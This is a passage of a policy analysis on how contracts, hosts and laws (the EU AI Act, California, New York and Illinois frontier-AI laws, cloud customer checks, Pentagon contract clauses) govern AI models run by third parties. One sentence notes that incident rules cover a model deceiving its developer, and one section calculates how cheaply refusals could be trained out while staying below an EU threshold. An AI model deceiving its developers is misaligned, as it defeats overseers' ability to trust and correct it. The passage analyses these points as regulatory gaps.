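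Some terms instead make customers responsible for reporting. Cohere, another developer on Bedrock, requires a customer to report any user's breach immediately and follow Cohere's instructions, which may include ending the user's access. Anthropic requires prompt notice if an account is compromised. These clauses rely on customers to report themselves or their own paying users.

A host's duty to report misuse would be more useful if each report had to name the model, the kind of misuse, the customer and the action taken, with a short deadline for serious cases. The host could often leave the prompts out of the report. It should include the customer's identity because someone suspended on Bedrock can otherwise move to Google Cloud the same day. But a mistaken report could get an innocent company blocked everywhere, so the developer would need to hear the customer's side before acting on the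 report.

Audit rights would let a developer check whether the host or integrator does what it promised. Anthropic may question its Bedrock customers, but its terms give it no general right to inspect their systems. Technical tests can show that a host is running the right model, but not whether it investigates the abuse it finds.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has shown that a host can enforce its own terms against a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The unit kept much of the material in a data centre in the Netherlands.

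Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military after earlier press reports and employee protests. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August report, it hired an outside law firm to investigate again.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including that the defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled some storage and AI subscriptions. Smith wrote that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

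The reviewers had not opened any of the customer's files and relied instead on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages between employees. Microsoft could see from these records how much storage the ministry was using, but apparently could not tell whose voices were stored there. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments to customers.

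Microsoft enforced its own rule as host, and no AI developer had to intervene. But it acted late, and only after journalists supplied evidence that its earlier review had not found. The withdrawal may also have had little effect on the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and, according to sources, planned to transfer them to AWS.

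AWS's Responsible AI Policy forbids customers to use its AI services for "unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification". An army could argue that its own country's law allows the interception. Smith's principle was broader because it applied even if a government had authorised the surveillance. The applicable rule can therefore depend on the host, and a customer expelled by one host has a reason to look for another with weaker rules.

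### Whether strict terms drive customers away

Hosts earn money when customers use more computing power, so a thorough investigation can cost them staff wages and, if they lose the account, revenue. A host that never investigates can also truthfully say that it knew of no violation. Employees, journalists and the risk of public embarrassment give hosts a reason to investigate, as they did at Microsoft, but mostly in cases that reach the newspapers. Requiring hosts to keep records and report incidents would make it harder for them to plead ignorance, particularly if the developer could withhold its next model from a host that didn't comply.

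Developers are under commercial pressure too. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes Anthropic's September change to resistance from business customers. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. Anthropic had kept its stricter rule for less than three months. Its new system may be just as effective, but Anthropic offered some customers zero retention before that system was ready, so for a time they were without the replacement safeguard.

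If terms become too strict, some customers will run open-weight models on their own machines, where no developer or host can monitor them. Ansari cites research suggesting that limits on one kind of access can move the risk elsewhere. This is the hardest objection to answer because it applies to contract terms, customer checks and monitoring, and because the customers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave.

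Some large companies that disliked Anthropic's retention rule stayed, and more than 100 of them helped design the alternative. This suggests that a developer with a clearly better model has room to bargain. These were established organisations in fields such as finance, healthcare, law and retail, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a determined attacker would act. Strict terms are worth having mainly on models that no open-weight model can yet match. On older models, which are easy to replace, the same terms would mostly inconvenience honest customers.

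## Legal duties of developers, hosts and government buyers

A law can bind a company that never accepted a developer's terms, so it could cover some cases that contracts don't. Most of the laws passed so far bind the developer, even when another company runs its model. They require much less of the host and almost nothing of an army that uses the model.

### Providers, deployers and modifiers in the European Union

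The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as Claude or Llama, can do many tasks. It becomes part of a system when someone adds what people need to use it, such as a chat window.

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes the two main roles under the Act. A provider develops a model or system and markets it under its own name, and most duties fall on providers. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as an insurer does when it runs a chatbot for its customers. The Act's deployer is therefore usually the host's customer, whereas in Ansari's study the deployer is the company that serves the model.

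A provider cannot avoid the EU AI Act by hosting its model abroad or having another company host it. The Act covers companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count offering a model through a cloud service as placing it on the market. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Anthropic therefore remains Claude's provider when it sells the model to Europeans through Bedrock.

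Article 55 of the Act adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must test the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model".

AWS owns that infrastructure on Bedrock, but Anthropic has the article 55 duty and can fulfil it only by requiring protections from AWS and checking that they work. If thieves copied Claude's weights from an AWS data centre, the Commission could ask Anthropic to explain the failure. AWS has general security duties under a separate EU cybersecurity law, but none under article 55 for a model it only hosts.

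The Act can also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider. The guidelines, quoted by PYMNTS, limit this to modifications that cause "a significant change in the model’s generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

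A third is a very high threshold for the changes that matter most to safety. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed for training as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24

A third of this is 2.1 × 10^24. Suppose that someone trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests, using 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each:

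6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18

The threshold is 500,000 times higher, so the modifier could remove the refusals and stay far below it. Orrick describes the threshold as only an "indicative criterion", and the guidelines mention systemic risk as well as capabilities. The Commission could therefore decide that a dangerous modification was significant even if it fell far below the threshold. But a company that had read the Commission's FAQ would reasonably expect the Commission not to do so.

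**Military use is mostly outside the Act.** Article 2 excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of organisation involved. The exclusion therefore covers a contractor that runs a targeting system for a European army as well as the army itself. If a police force also uses the system for ordinary policing, the exclusion does not cover that use.

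The Act's military exclusion refers to AI systems rather than models, so a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to armies and civilians presumably keeps its duties as the model's provider, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents. But the Act makes no one responsible for checking how armies use the model.

Many rules for organisations that use AI have yet to take effect, even for civilian uses. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has delayed its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in education and the administration of justice, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

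### An open-weight model on an independent host

Suppose a Chinese company trains the 70-billion-weight model described above and publishes it under a free public licence. A German cloud company downloads the weights and sells access to the model. A French insurer uses this service to build a chatbot that answers questions about claims.

The Chinese company is the model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer remains the provider when it uploads its model to another company's online repository. The German company does more than a repository by running the model, but it did not train the model or have it trained. The chatbot is a system, and the French insurer is both its provider and its deployer.

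Who counts as the provider can change if the host alters the model or the developer restricts its licence. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a downstream company becomes the provider when the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU.

| What happens | Who is the model's provider? |
|---|---|
| The German host runs the published weights unchanged | The Chinese developer |
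| The host removes the refusals with a small amount of training | Probably still the Chinese developer |
| The host retrains the model with more than a third of the original computing power | The host, for its modification |
| The developer's licence excludes the EU | Probably the French insurer, which put the model into a system for the EU market |

The last result could be awkward for the insurer, which would have to document a model it had not trained. The only company with the necessary information would have no duty to help. A careful insurer would check the licence before building anything.

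In the basic example, the developer has few duties either. The Act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from most of its documentation requirements, though the developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The rules for general-purpose models don't require the German host to filter requests, keep logs or identify its customers.

If training had taken more than 10^25 calculations, the developer would also have to reduce the model's systemic risks. It could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it could make the German host run a filter only if the licence required one. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but the provider cannot retrieve copies others have downloaded.

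Ansari finds the same omission in the older American and British approaches, which also base their duties on the computing power used in training and impose none on running a model. This made sense when a model's abilities depended almost entirely on its training. A finished model can now produce better results if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times, and whoever runs the model decides how much of this to allow.

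### How three states define developing and deploying

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most powerful AI models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that these laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect includes every major developer. A federal executive order has established only a voluntary scheme.

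The state laws cover "frontier models", whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. The model in the European example needed about one-sixteenth as many, so the state laws would not cover it. Crowell & Moring says that only a handful of models now exceed the threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

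AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". It defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model, whether to use it, change it, copy it or combine it with other programs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines both terms in the same words.

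The engrossed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), an official version from before final passage, differs only slightly. The table compares the three.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a frontier developer? | A person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model | Same as California | A person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model |
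| Which access does not count as deployment? | Mainly for "developing or evaluating" the model | Same as California | Mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model |
| Can a government be a "person"? | Not specified | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
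| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

When Anthropic supplies Claude to AWS, it deploys the model under all three laws because it makes the model available to a third party. It must publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the model's release, and the report must include any general restrictions on use. The same duty applies to developers that sell only through cloud companies.

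The laws also require a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not. If the framework commits the developer to adequate safeguards on partners' services, as Anthropic's did in 2024, the developer could violate the law by neglecting those services.

The developer can still weaken such a promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a company to count as large, so bad publicity might hurt the developer more than the fine.

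A host has almost no duties of its own. AWS did not train Claude, so it is not Claude's frontier developer. If Amazon trains a frontier model, its duties cover that model but not the others it hosts.

New York's law is less clear about whether it covers hosts. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* forbids large frontier developers to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A later part of the section penalises "any person" who does so without a current filing. Read alone, that part might cover a host, since a host operates a model. But it is more natural to read it as covering only developers, because the law requires nobody else to file.

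Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, so it may be able to settle the question.

The Californian and New York definitions probably don't cover integrators either. A company that retrains Claude or Llama for military planning has trained a model in the everyday sense, but the definitions also require the developer to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. An integrator's modest retraining would fall far short of this unless a court also counted the original developer's computing power.

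**A contractor's test does not count as deployment.** All three laws exclude access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so Anthropic did not have to publish a report before Irregular tested its unreleased models. The exclusion is sensible because a developer often needs such tests to write the report. The developer's framework must still address catastrophic risks, which the laws define to include risks from both development and deployment.

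The reporting rules would probably not have covered the summer's incidents at Irregular. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or the kind of catastrophe the laws aim to prevent, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The term also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe much more likely. The break-ins to a few companies' systems were serious, but nobody reported harm on that scale. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview would not qualify either. Developers can therefore legally keep quiet about many of the incidents that would show whether their contractors are careful.

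Contractors' staff also have less protection if they speak up. California protects a developer's employees from retaliation if they work on serious safety risks, but an amendment removed this protection for contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis. An engineer at a test firm who noticed an open internet connection would have to rely on other laws for protection.

A developer may also know too little about a partner-run model to file a useful report. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, addressed part of this problem in a memorandum when she signed the original RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her as saying that if an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of its knowledge. This is fair to the developer, but asking the company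 that modified the model would be more useful.

**Federal use is largely exempt.** None of the laws counts a risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" as catastrophic. California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and a frontier developer. Read literally, this exemption covers only contracts to which the developer is a party. If the Pentagon buys Claude from Palantir, its contract is with Palantir, so Anthropic might be unable to rely on the exemption. The legislature may not have intended this, and no court appears to have considered it.

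### Independent audits

Illinois is the first state to make large developers pay an outside firm to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This duty starts in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

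Other states have considered requiring audits. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required outside audits of developers' safeguards but was vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped an audit requirement from its final law. In May 2026 Senator Gounardes introduced New York State Senate Bill 10373, which would add outside verification. The verifier would also check whether the developer's public statements about its framework were consistent with the findings.

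Under the engrossed Illinois text, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It must report any material failures to comply and assess the developer's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for compliance by employees and contractors. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

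An auditor could therefore ask Anthropic how it supervises Irregular, or what it requires of AWS. But the right of access applies only to the developer's side. If Anthropic has no logs from Bedrock, it cannot hand any over, and the audit provision does not oblige AWS to open its own. The auditor could report that the developer had failed to check a partner's safeguards, but might be unable to find out whether they worked.

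Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits that examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes decisions about safety. They argue that testing a model alone can mislead, because risk also depends on the hardware and the organisation around it. This reasoning applies well to a hosted model, whose filters and hardware may belong to another company.

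Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them, and at the fourth they can rule out serious deception by the developer. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. They recommend the first level for leading models in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The second level gives auditors more access to confidential information.

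They define the audit as a check on developers, however, so it would cover a partner's service mainly through the developer's own claims and records. An auditor asked to confirm that "our safeguards meet the framework on every platform" would need the host's cooperation. The simplest solution would be for developers to require hosts to give the auditor access, with strict limits on what it could read. Large hosts might resist a separate auditor for every developer, but they could agree on one audit that all the developers accepted.

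Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest automated monitoring for changes in a service's behavior or configuration, and new reviews after serious incidents. When a partner runs the model, this monitoring would have to include the partner's service, since the partner can switch off a filter after an audit.

### Identifying cloud customers

The proposals that most directly concern hosts initially focused on training models. In 2023, Egan and Heim argued that the US government should make cloud companies identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power for advanced AI development. Banks already have similar "know your customer" rules to prevent money laundering.

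Heim and others developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). As Ansari summarises it, cloud companies could do four jobs for a regulator: protect models and equipment, keep records, verify what customers say and enforce the rules. As with customer checks, these jobs are easier when customers rent chips for training than when they send requests to a finished model.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

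The proposal would have done much less about the use of finished models. A foreign company that rented machines to run DeepSeek-R1 would have had to prove its identity, but the cloud company would not have had to report the use, because nobody was training a model. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose, so it probably would not have applied to a company that only sent prompts to a model on Bedrock, where AWS chooses the software. It also would not have applied to American contractors and agencies, because they were not foreign customers.

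The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposed identification requirement was based on a presidential order from January 2021, but the proposed reporting requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Cloud companies may still check their customers for commercial reasons or because a developer requires it.

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet. The Commerce Department has generally treated such rentals as a service rather than an export. In May 2025 it warned that a cloud company might still need a licence if it knew that a customer would use the chips to train a model for certain military or weapons purposes.

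The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control remote use of restricted chips much as it controls their export. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. It would apply to whoever provides the access, so a company could not avoid the controls by keeping the chips in a third country.

Its effect on hosted models would depend on the regulations that followed. A person who sends Claude a question is, in a sense, using a restricted chip remotely, but requiring a licence for every such request would be unworkable. A narrower rule might cover only customers who control what the chips run. Under that rule, Chinese companies could not rent the chips to train their own models, but they could still use a finished model if its host accepted them.

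Neither measure would enforce a developer's usage policy. A verified customer can still use a model for surveillance, and a licence to use a chip does not show what the customer will ask the model to do. Customer identification is more useful for investigating misuse than for preventing it.

### What government buyers may demand

The January 2026 instruction to put "any lawful use" into Pentagon contracts binds the department's officials, who had until July to carry it out. The clause binds Palantir, AWS or OpenAI only once that company signs a contract containing it. A later defence secretary could withdraw the instruction without asking Congress.

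The instruction nevertheless affects developers that never deal with the Pentagon directly. If an integrator promises the Pentagon any lawful use of its software, but its contract with the developer forbids mass surveillance, it has promised more than it is entitled to supply. It must persuade the developer to drop the limit, switch to another model or risk breaking one of the contracts. The "any lawful use" clause has the opposite effect to a flow-down clause, because it pressures every company above the customer in the supply chain to remove the developer's limits.

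The General Services Administration's draft clause against refusals based on a supplier's discretionary policies would create a similar difficulty for companies that sell to civilian agencies. A reseller that leaves a policy out of its contract still cannot remove refusals that are part of the model's weights. Unless the developer supplied a more permissive version, the reseller would be promising something it could not control. The clause imposes no duty unless the agency adopts it and puts it into contracts.

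The government could also use its buying power to strengthen safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend that agencies require independent audits when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements for health and defence. A contract could require the host, the integrator and the developer to give the same auditor access. This would cover parts of the supply chain that the state laws do not.

### Should Congress set the limits on military AI?

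In April 2026, Axios reported that Google's agreement with the Pentagon was more permissive than OpenAI's, although both companies claimed the same red lines. The Pentagon can choose another supplier if one company's terms are inconvenient. A supplier could not waive a statutory limit to win a contract, and the limit would apply to the Pentagon itself, whether it used Gemini through Google, Claude through Palantir or an open-weight model on its own machines.

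An "any lawful use" clause would make such a statute more effective. If Congress prohibited a use, that use would fall outside every contract containing the clause, without renegotiation.

Congress has made little progress on limiting military AI. A 2023 bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous AI system without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it, and later adopted only a statement of policy on human control of nuclear weapons. Axios reported that campaigners hoped to add broader limits on military AI to the annual defence policy bill, which committees in both chambers were due to consider that summer. It is unclear whether any such limits will become law.

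Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" to give people time to think before approving an AI weapon's action. It also wants Congress to verify AI systems thoroughly before the Pentagon awards a contract. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, wants more transparency in the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies and better testing of systems before use.

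The five-second rule has the advantage of being measurable. An operator who had to consider 300 suggested targets for five seconds each would need at least:

300 × 5 = 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes

This rule would prevent the operator from approving the whole list with one click. A log could record whether the operator had waited, but not whether they had checked anything, and five seconds is very little time to decide whether to kill someone. The rule would therefore work better as a minimum than as a definition of human control. It could also be dangerous in defence against incoming missiles, where an operator may not have five seconds, so Congress would probably have to include exceptions.

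Defenders of supplier terms can reply that a statute is hard to enforce when the military's use of a model is secret. Someone the military wrongly targets abroad is unlikely to learn which model was involved, let alone persuade an American court to hear the case. Congress can ask questions, but it depends on the Pentagon for much of the evidence. A developer that operates its own filters, as OpenAI says it does, might block a forbidden use before it happens.

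This is a good reason to keep some of the developer's safeguards, but not to let developers choose the limits. Anthropic's contract had two clear limits, but the company had no way to enforce them on classified networks, so supplier terms can be as hard to enforce as a statute. Congress could prohibit a use and require the Pentagon to keep logs that an inspector with a security clearance can read, whichever company hosts the model.
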